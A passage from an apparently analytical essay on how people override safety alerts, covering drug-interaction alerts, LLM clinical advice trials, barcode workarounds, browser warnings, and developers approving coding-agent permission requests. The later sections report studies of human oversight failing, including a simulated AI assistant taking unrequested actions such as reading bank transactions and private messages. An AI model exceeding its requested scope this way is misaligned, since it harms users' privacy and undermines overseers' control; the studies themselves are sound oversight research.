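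Records also leave out much of what a doctor knows. Cho and colleagues sometimes could not find evidence in the chart that a patient had tolerated a drug, the reason doctors gave most often for overriding an alert. A doctor may have learned this from the patient and never written it down. Reviewers who count such cases as mistakes will miss the doctor's private information, which is one of the main things an override could reveal. Reviewers can also be too generous. Slight and colleagues accepted that a patient had "tolerated" a combination if enough time had passed since the newer drug was started. The patient could have been taking both drugs during that time, but the combination may still have caused trouble.

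### Advice from language models

A language model writes new advice for each patient, so reviewers have to judge the advice as well as the clinician's response to it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, checked the notes of half the clinicians and showed a red alert when it found a critical problem.

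Family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers considered 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0 percent of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the model may have helped modestly or not at all. Good advice may not change the outcome, since many patients recover anyway. Clinicians also ignored much of the model's advice, so the trial does not show what would have happened if they had followed it.

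Accepted advice also needs review. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians read 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found that a model had made harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of these, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. Reviewers who looked only at rejected advice would have missed more than half of the harmful recommendations.

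Language models might eventually make it affordable to review accepted alerts. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports that pharmacists working with a model reached 61 percent accuracy on 91 prescribing errors in invented cases. For errors that could do serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone. Newer models would probably do better, but finding a planted error is easier to score than deciding whether a doctor had good reason to ignore a warning. A hospital could test a model on that decision by giving it overridden and accepted alerts that experts had already judged, with the doctors' responses removed.

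## The reasons operators give

Experts reviewing a patient's chart cannot see what the doctor knew but never wrote down. The obvious remedy is to ask the doctor, and many hospitals' software requires doctors to choose a reason for an override before the order goes through. Researchers have also read the comments that doctors type, interviewed nurses and questioned computer users seconds after a click. Operators are often the only people who know the information behind an override. But they may give a respectable reason they thought of afterwards, and those who weren't paying attention may not realize that they weren't.

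### Choosing from a menu

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the menus of override reasons from ten American sites and found 177 different reasons. The shortest menu had 3 options and the longest had 100, many of them irrelevant to drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78 percent of overrides: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk".

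Taken at face value, these answers suggest different causes for the overrides. A doctor who chooses "not clinically significant" is disputing the alert, while one who chooses "benefit outweighs risk" accepts that the danger is real but thinks stopping would do more harm. A doctor who promises to monitor the patient plans to control the risk in another way.

But a doctor in a hurry wants to close the menu, and any option will close it. Suppose 60 percent of doctors answer honestly, and a fifth of those choose "will monitor". If the other 40 percent click the first option on the list, and that option is "will monitor", it will account for 52 percent of all answers, though honest choices of it will make up only 12 percent. A hospital could measure this effect by shuffling the order of the options and seeing how much the answers change.

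At the two Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, doctors gave no reason for 37.7 percent of overrides. For another 43.3 percent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. They typed their own entry 13,461 times, and 68 percent of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The Massachusetts primary care doctors in Slight and colleagues' review had to choose one of five reasons. They chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9 percent of overrides, a promise to adjust the dose for 16.9 percent and "patient has already tolerated combination" for 15.7 percent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the same order at another hospital, with 33.0, 27.1 and 25.7 percent. Doctors in both places may have had similar motives, but the almost identical wording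 of the menus could also explain the match. Slight and colleagues suspect that some doctors picked a reason at random, because doctors sometimes claimed that a patient had tolerated a combination when the chart showed no sign of it.

### Checking a promise

A promise to monitor is easier to check than most reasons, because the test should appear in the patient's record. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for ordering each test, such as three days for methotrexate and two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. Doctors missed most of these deadlines, but they kept 21 of 35 promises to adjust the dose.

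Wright and colleagues point out that a doctor usually has to take an extra step after the alert has gone, which is easy to forget. But the Massachusetts software let doctors order follow-up tests as they overrode the alert, so inconvenience probably explains only some of the broken promises.

A missing test doesn't prove the promise was insincere, since the doctor may have forgotten or another clinic may have done the test. A completed test doesn't prove the doctor meant it either, because patients on some of these drugs have regular blood tests anyway. A stronger check would compare these patients with others on the same drugs whose doctors had chosen a different reason. If both groups were tested equally often, the hospital could not use the promise to predict what the doctor would do. Slight and colleagues did not make this comparison.

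The patient's chart supported the stated reason in 67 of 143 overrides by staff physicians, 49 of 59 by nurses and 33 of 34 by medical assistants. Physicians may have been less careful about following up, or they may more often have chosen reasons that required follow-up.

### Irritated comments

Doctors typed an explanation for only 18 of the 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed, but 15 of these gave specific information. In four cases the patient had stopped taking one of the drugs, and in three someone had already told the patient not to take the drugs together. A menu of reasons can easily leave out private information like this.

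For another 80 overrides, doctors chose "other" and typed nothing. The reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. A blank answer is therefore poor evidence that the doctor had no reason. However, the doctors may not have had these reasons in mind, and it is easier to find any possible reason in the notes than a particular test done by a deadline.

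Comments can also reveal faults in the software. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital network that ran the same primary care practices, a student noticed by chance that some override comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues followed this up in *Cranky comments* by examining all 120 rules that received at least ten comments between May 2015 and March 2017. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic.

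One alert was meant to appear when a patient on digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor objected, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", a level well above the alert's limit of 3.0. The reviewer found that the alert went off whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged sample, where the software expected a number. Correcting this cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

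Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol. The software had filed carvedilol under a separate class the rule did not include. One doctor commented, "you are stupid". A third alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, even if they used it only as eye drops.

Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, meaning they had gone off at least once when, by their own logic, they shouldn't have. Another 13 worked as written but left out important information from the chart. Together these made up more than a quarter of the 282 rules in use. A rule counted as broken after one misfire, so the figures do not show what share of its alerts were false.

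Aaron and colleagues also tested ways of finding the faulty rules without reading every comment. They would have expected 12 or 13 faulty rules in a random selection of 20. The 20 rules with the most comments per alert included only 8 faulty ones. When they ranked rules by how many of their comments contained irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A simple statistical classifier trained on labeled comments found 17.

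What doctors wrote in their comments was therefore a good guide to whether a rule was faulty, though how often they commented was not. The word list would probably work less well at other hospitals, because the researchers built it from these hospitals' comments. Partners went on to email all the comments each day to the staff who maintain the alerts, with the irritated ones highlighted. The comments average only 25 characters, so reading them all is practical.

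A patient's chart can show whether their potassium was 4.3, but not whether a recommendation is wise. Doctors who overrode the kidney-disease alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* typed 98 comments. In some, they disagreed with the recommendation, and in others they left the decision to another doctor. Under Aaron and colleagues' criteria, a rule would count as sound if it worked as written and used all the relevant data, even if every doctor thought its advice was bad.

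### Workarounds with barcode scanners

Some ways of getting past a safeguard never appear in an override log. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a medicine and on the patient's wristband, so that software can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* recounts that Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. For example, nurses attached patients' barcodes to computer carts, or scanned several patients' medicines in advance and then carried them on a cart.

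A nurse who scans a barcode on the cart could give a drug to the wrong patient while the log records a correct match. If managers looked only at overrides, a ward where nurses did this would seem safer than one where they openly dismissed warnings.

*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* identifies 11 workarounds in one hospital, including one that the researchers never saw. A nurse admitted in an interview to detaching the scanner from its noisy computer cart at night to avoid waking patients. The motive was considerate, but a nurse at the bedside could no longer see a warning on the cart's screen.

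Researchers sometimes need to know the reason for an act to decide whether it counts as a workaround. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a literature review, counts failing to check a patient's wristband as a workaround when the reason is the time it takes. Otherwise, the same omission could be a simple lapse.

Managers can check many of the causes nurses give for overrides, although nurses may find it easier to blame the equipment than to admit to a habit. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reviews research on automated cabinets that dispense medicines on the ward. It connects nurses' overrides with queues at the cabinet, confusion about which overrides are allowed and prescriptions that doctors write too late. A hospital can time the queues and the prescriptions without relying on anyone's memory.

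### Asking right after the click

Researchers can reduce errors of memory by asking people while they are still at the screen. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about why they had heeded or overridden a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single problem, such as habituation, dominated.

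This is evidence that most overrides do not come from habit, but people who click from habit may not realize they are doing so. They may remember wanting to reach the site and give that as their reason, even if they never weighed the warning against it.

Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, asked Chrome users about a different kind of block, the prompt that appears when a website requests access to the camera, microphone or location, or permission to send notifications. The survey invitation appeared about five seconds after the user responded. Of 4,434 people who had allowed access, 73 percent gave at least one reason that Harbach classed as rational, trusting the site or needing the feature. Only 6 percent said they had wanted the prompt to go away.

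Another 8 percent said they could not remember what they had done. The share was 16 percent for notifications and 5 percent for the camera. Forgetting a choice so quickly suggests they paid little attention to it, so people can sometimes report their own inattention if asked right away.

The survey probably still underestimates how often users allow access out of habit. Users chose their reasons from a fixed list that did not include habit, and only 3 to 4 percent of those invited after allowing access answered even one question. People who click away pop-ups without reading them probably did the same with the survey invitation.

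### Developers who approve agents' requests

Coding agents put software developers in the same position many times a day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. One interviewee worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" because they were so similar. Another approved them without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

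In the survey, 21 percent said they approved requests by default and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, yet 70 percent said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. The difference may come from the wording, but it shows that a general claim to be careful is weak evidence of care. Admissions of carelessness are more credible, because most people would rather seem careful. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who had become less careful is higher than 34 percent.

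Some developers had a better reason to pay less attention, because they ran the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what it can damage. This lowers *H*, the size of the possible harm, so approving a request without reading it may be sensible. Other repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat them as a lasting preference.

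Of the developers surveyed, 77 percent also said they looked more carefully at more dangerous requests, those to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command planted for them. The testers were different people, and someone can look carefully and still miss a danger, but a stated intention to check is weak evidence that the check will work.

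In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless, but it is harder to justify when the action is reading a file of passwords.

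Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with these requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers can return to code later and compare it with the earlier version, but a command may delete a file or reveal a secret without leaving any trace in the code.

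Wu and colleagues had to discard 380 of their 583 submissions. Most had come in too quickly, and five identified themselves as bots or language models. Such screening is necessary when a survey pays people to answer, but it may also remove real developers who rush through both surveys and permission prompts.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents seemed less careful than those who did not. Seventy percent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that informed developers may watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request. Informed developers may also be more aware of their shortcuts or more willing to admit them. If so, the two groups could be approving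 requests in much the same way.

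## Experiments with planted dangers and altered warnings

It is hard to tell from ordinary requests whether developers check them as carefully as they claim, because nobody knows which of the approved commands were dangerous. Testers can solve this by planting dangers themselves. Every block on a planted danger is valid, so *π* is 1, the override rate *r* equals *m*, and no expert has to judge the cases afterwards.

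Experimenters can also vary how accurate the signal is, what it looks like or how often people see it. If they randomly assign people to the different versions, they can attribute differences in overriding to the signal.

### Fictional guns in airport baggage

Airport security has used planted dangers for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a system that the FAA was about to introduce at airport checkpoints. The system, called *threat image projection*, added images of guns and other weapons to X-rays of carry-on bags at random and recorded whether the screener noticed them. A screener who misses a gun isn't overriding a block, since no software has flagged the bag, but here too the airport knows the right answer because it planted the image.

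In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9 percent of bags. When screeners pressed a button to report a suspicious item, they learned at once whether it was fictional.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. Those who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, but screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may recognize images they have seen before. A screener who spots 90 percent of the planted images will therefore probably miss more than 10 percent of real threats.

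Planting dangers can also change the behavior it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and real bombs are extremely rare, so regular fictional threats may keep screeners more alert. An airport that plants nothing could therefore have a higher *m*.

Testing an individual takes many planted dangers. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. If a test has reliability *R*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

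*kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

Buser and colleagues found that this formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted their data well. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, a usual minimum for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which specialists ideally want before a score has consequences for one person, would have taken 357 images. By the same formula, a single image has a reliability of about 0.02. Testers who plant one danger per person can therefore estimate *m* for a group, but can't tell which of its members are careless.

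### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic planted one danger per person in its August 2026 study of permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused, so *m* is 86.4 percent, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

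Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Testers may also have learned that the commands were nearly always harmless and become less willing to refuse any of them. Signal detection theory offers a way to check this. Suppose testers refused 3 percent of harmless commands early on. If they later became less willing to refuse but could still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones just as well as before, their refusal rate for harmless commands would have fallen to about 0.5 percent as the rate for dangerous ones fell from 17 to 5 percent. If they had stopped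 reading, the two refusal rates would have moved closer together. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they had little to lose. Developers with their own files at stake might check more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was obvious. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and it published the study when it made auto mode the default. An independent team should repeat the test with developers working on their own code.

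Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused 137 of those 937, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. This is a discouraging result for human review, but people are most likely to catch what software misses when they have information it lacks, and testers in an unfamiliar project had very little.

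### What an approval or a refusal adds

With an *m* of 0.864, an approval multiplies the odds that a command was safe by at most 1.16. Real Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of their prompts. If testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, *c* would be 0.97 and the multiplier would be 1.12.

A refusal multiplies the same odds by

(1 − *c*)/(1 − *m*) = 0.03/0.136 = 0.22,

which lowers them about 4.5-fold. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, so the odds that a command is safe are 99 to 1. After an approval they are about 111 to 1, and after a refusal about 22 to 1. A refusal is much more informative than an approval, even though more than 95 percent of the refused commands would still be safe.

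The figure of 4.5 is less certain than the 1.16, because it combines testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands with ordinary users' refusal rate for all prompts. If the testers had refused 10 percent of harmless prompts, a refusal would lower the odds only 1.4-fold. If they had refused 13.6 percent, a refusal would not change the odds. The limit of 1.16 holds in every case, because it depends only on *m*.

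### Choosing to be asked

Users could avoid some of these decisions by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions.

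One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 decided only on actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199, or 67 percent. People who decided on every action approved 40 percent, and those who had help from the model approved 46 percent.

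| Share of prompts approved | People who decided on every action | People who set rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
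| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The rule setters may have been careless, but it is hard to attribute that to too many prompts. They saw about 11 on average, while the people who decided on every action saw 18 and were stricter. The stricter group also paid attention, approving 94 percent of the necessary actions but only 40 percent of the unrequested ones.

Part of the difference comes from who was asked. Ten of the 35 rule setters chose "never" for private information, so only the more permissive ones saw the prompts about bank transactions and private messages. If we count the "allow" and "never" rules as decisions too, the rule setters let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or 60 percent. That reduces the gap with the people who decided on every action from 26 percentage points to 20. Setting some rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's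 groups differed in too many ways to test this.

There is good evidence that many approvals reflected a preference. People can welcome an action they did not request, and they probably welcomed a call to confirm a flight. The rule setters were much more willing to let the assistant phone the airport than to let it announce their trip in public, so they were not approving everything blindly.

"Ask" was also often a sensible choice. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, a rule setter gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. A single "allow" or "never" rule would have been wrong for one of the examples.

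Seventeen of the 23 rule setters who were asked let the assistant read private messages that no task required, which is harder to defend. But the messages weren't real, and participants were earning $10 for about 11 minutes' work, so they may not have cared. Yan suggests collecting people's reasons for approving. Adding an action that nobody could want, like Anthropic's dangerous command, would test carelessness more directly. The 67 percent is not an estimate of *m*, because some of the approved actions should have gone ahead.

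Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, although the rule setters stopped the fewest unrequested actions. Users' sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how well a permission system protects them.

### Alarms that people can check

Manzey and colleagues could set exactly how often an alarm was right in their simulated chemical plant. In four experiments, 256 students responded to the alarm while doing other work. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a student who couldn't check an alarm would score best by ignoring it if it was right less than half the time.

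In the experiment where participants could not check the alarms, 35 students had an alarm that was right 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. Sixteen of them ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms, sixteen responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Manzey and colleagues regard ignoring the alarms as largely rational, though not from the point of view of safety. Because the students could not tell true alarms from false ones, their overrides did not show which alarms were false.

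Another 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was right. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, the students checked most of them, and 98 percent of their decisions about alarms were correct. Nobody with the two least accurate alarms ignored more than 90 percent of them. The alarms were no more accurate than before, but an override was now strong evidence that the alarm had been false.

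Checking alarms reduced the work people did on a second task. Among students whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 for those who couldn't. Nearly doubling the time a check took, to 14 seconds, made people check only slightly less often.

Adding a third task had a larger effect. When the alarm was right 10 percent of the time, students again ignored most alarms, and 3 of 12 ignored more than 90 percent, but when it was right 30 percent of the time, checking remained the most common response. So workload seems to be most harmful when people already expect an alarm to be false. A hospital could easily miss this if it compared busy and quiet shifts for just one type of alert.

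The laboratory check was unusually good because it was quick and never wrong. Hospital software could show a recent ECG or potassium result beside an alert, but a doctor might still need to examine the patient. Users facing a browser's certificate warning usually have even less information, because the warning looks much the same whether the cause is an attack or a badly configured website.

### Redesigning Chrome's certificate warning

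In 2013, Chrome users overrode certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome to find out how much of this 37-point gap came from the design of the warnings. (SSL is the encryption system that uses the certificates.) They randomly assigned users to one of seven versions and recorded responses to 130,754 warnings over ten days.

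Chrome users overrode 67.9 percent of the standard warnings and 56.1 percent of the copies of the Firefox warning. Firefox also showed a final confirmation window, which the copy left out. Allowing for that, the researchers estimate that warning design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers. The rest must have come from other differences between the browsers or their users.

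Several details of the warnings had almost no effect on how often people overrode them. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning left the override rate at 68.9 percent, and removing the human figure from the Firefox copy left it at 55.9 percent. An extra click hardly discouraged anyone either, since 98 percent of people who took the first step to get past the warning also took the second.

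The following year, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested a new warning in simpler language. Its design also steered people toward the safe choice, with a bright blue button for leaving the site and the link to continue hidden behind the word "Advanced". They also tested the new text in the old design, which let them separate the effect of the wording from that of the layout.

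| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The buttons and layout accounted for nearly all of the effect. After Google released the gray version, the share of warnings that ordinary users heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent. Four months later it was still 61 percent, so novelty probably wasn't the main cause.

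People understood the new warning little better than the old one. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50 percent. After reading the new text, 49 percent chose correctly, compared with 38 percent after reading the old. When asked what information a hacker might see on a bank's website, 18 percent answered correctly with either text.

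Users saw the old or new design at random, so the share of warnings that were valid should have been about the same in both groups. But the override rate was 69 percent with the old design and 42 percent with the new one. At least 27 of every 69 overrides of the old warning, or about 40 percent, would therefore not have happened with the new one. Because the certificate rule was the same in both groups, a large part of the original 69 percent was due to the warning's design, not users' judgment of the rule.

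The same reasoning would apply if a change in wording alone changed the override rate. New wording can give people information they lacked, but if their understanding doesn't improve, a lower override rate is weak evidence that they are making better decisions. They may be choosing the easiest option on the screen. Some may not have found the link to continue, although Felt and colleagues saw no complaints about this in Chrome's help center.

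The extra caution could also be mostly misplaced. The researchers didn't know which warnings were caused by real attacks. If 5 percent were, the new design could have prevented at most 5 mistaken overrides per 100 warnings. The other 22 or more people it turned back would have been trying to reach legitimate sites. Felt and colleagues preferred to err on the side of safety, and hoped that lower override rates would persuade website owners to fix their certificates. To find out whether a new design lowers *m* more than *c*, an experimenter would have to test it on warnings whose validity is known.

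### Three weeks of the same warning

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues came close to such an experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. For some apps, the list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or recording through the microphone at any time.

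The researchers had told the students to reject apps with any of these permissions and had quizzed them to make sure they could recognize the permissions. The researchers also pretended to have no connection with the store, so that the dangers they had planted would seem real.

About half of the students saw a warning that always looked the same, and the rest saw one whose color, layout or animation kept changing. Both groups initially heeded 87 percent of the warnings that flagged a danger. After three weeks, the figure was 55 percent for the fixed warning and 76 percent for the changing one. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can become less careful without seeing hundreds of prompts.

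This could be habituation to how the warning looked, but the students may also have learned that ignoring it did no harm. Nobody in either group was harmed, so that lesson alone can't explain why the changing warning worked better. At the end, the students rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, which suggests that they still believed in the danger. However, the researchers had told them which permissions to worry about, which may have influenced their ratings.

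The smaller decline in the group with the changing warning, from 87 to 76 percent, is harder to explain. These students may have grown used to the warnings despite the changes, decided that the danger was exaggerated, or become bored with a task they were doing for course credit. The results cover only the 102 of the 134 students who took part for at least seven days.

In a separate five-day experiment, Vance and colleagues showed people 260 images of warnings a day while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. As a warning was repeated, activity fell in the visual areas of people's brains, and their eyes rested on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. These results support habituation as a cause of the decline in the app store, because the people in the scanner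 made no decisions and so could not have learned that overriding was harmless.

A break between warnings also helped in the app store. The odds that a student would heed a warning of real danger were about 2.2 times as high when at least a day had passed since the last warning. Designers who can't make a warning more accurate may therefore still benefit from showing it less often.

Habituation also makes overrides less useful as evidence about a rule. At the start, students overrode 13 percent of the dangerous warnings, so an override could have raised the odds that a warning was false by a factor of up to 7.7. By the end, the maximum factor was 2.2 for the fixed warning and 4.2 for the changing one. A team judging the store's rule by its overrides would have had better evidence in the first few days than after three weeks, even though the later log would have contained far more overrides.

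## Outcomes with and without the freedom to override

A hospital that finds its doctors overriding valid blocks can replace them with hard stops, which doctors can't override. This prevents correct overrides as well as mistaken ones, so it may do more harm than good. The most direct way to find out is to choose at random which doctors can override and compare what happens to their patients. Such trials are rare, but economists have developed ways to get similar evidence from ordinary records, mostly of bail and hiring decisions.

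### A nearly hard stop

The blood thinner warfarin is more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." In August 2006, Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. For one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. Clinicians could get past the block only by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. The other group kept the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

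Clinicians heeded 111 of the 194 nearly hard stops (57 percent), compared with 20 of 148 alerts (14 percent) in the other group. The researchers counted an alert as heeded if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it after six because four patients in the nearly hard-stop group had gone without treatment they needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, in International Business Times, reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the alert "later caused harm".

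Clinicians obeyed these false blocks, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes the warfarin cases as "inadvertent" discontinuation. Clinicians can evidently obey a block without weighing it, just as they can click past one without reading it.

At the other group's rate of 13.5 percent, clinicians would have heeded about 26 of the 194 nearly hard stops instead of 111. The stricter alert therefore stopped about 85 more orders and caused at least four delays. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 orders would have led to serious bleeding, and the trial was far too small to measure that. If a serious bleed is ten times as bad as one of these delays, the stricter alert did more good than harm if at least about one in 210 such orders would have caused a serious bleed.

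The ethics board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the stricter alert was so obviously better that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical. But even the rule against prescribing the two drugs together, which Strom considers unusually well founded, has exceptions. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both, in some cases for a good reason such as HIV.

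### Requiring a response

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a milder alert about combining warfarin with ibuprofen-type painkillers. Half of the 1,963 clinicians saw an ordinary warning, and the rest saw one that required a response. They heeded 28 percent of the ordinary warnings and 25 percent of the others.

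After adjustment, the odds of an override were 1.22 times as high when a response was required, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. The researchers conclude that requiring a response had no effect, but the new alert could have been moderately better or a good deal worse. The interval does exclude an effect close to that of the nearly hard stop, which cut the odds of an override to 0.12 times those in its comparison group.

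An extra click made little difference in Felt and colleagues' Chrome experiment either. People who have decided to go ahead will usually click once more, and so will people who aren't reading. A phone call to the pharmacist takes much more effort. The four delays suggest that this effort can hold up clinicians who have a good reason, although in theory it should deter only careless ones.

### Other hard stops

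TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review by Powers and colleagues at Yale of 32 articles on hard stops. Of the 15 studies that measured how staff delivered care, 11 found an improvement. About half of the studies that measured patients' health also found an improvement, such as fewer blood clots in trauma patients. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two worked equally well.

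None of the studies compared how often patients were injured under hard stops and soft stops, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to let doctors override. Hard stops will nearly always look better in a study that measures only compliance, because they enforce it.

Hard stops can also make the records less reliable. At one hospital, clinicians avoided a note template because it would not let them continue until they stated the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. At another, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to avoid triggering a hard stop. As with nurses' barcode workarounds, the log would then contain no override, and the patient would also have a false medical record. A trial should therefore follow every patient whose clinician had the hard stop, including those for whom it never went off.

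Even the benefit of ordinary alerts, which doctors can override, is uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of the injuries they were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a moderate harm.

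Reviews of alerts in general are more favorable but rest on weak studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing with alerts. Seven found a benefit to patients, but few of the others looked for one. Most of the 69 did not meet the review's quality criteria.

If doctors override nine alerts in ten, even an excellent rule can change few patient outcomes, so a weak result for patients does not show that the rule behind the alerts is bad. To tell a bad rule from a good one that doctors ignore, researchers need to know what would have happened if the doctors had followed the alerts.

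### Bail judges and release rates

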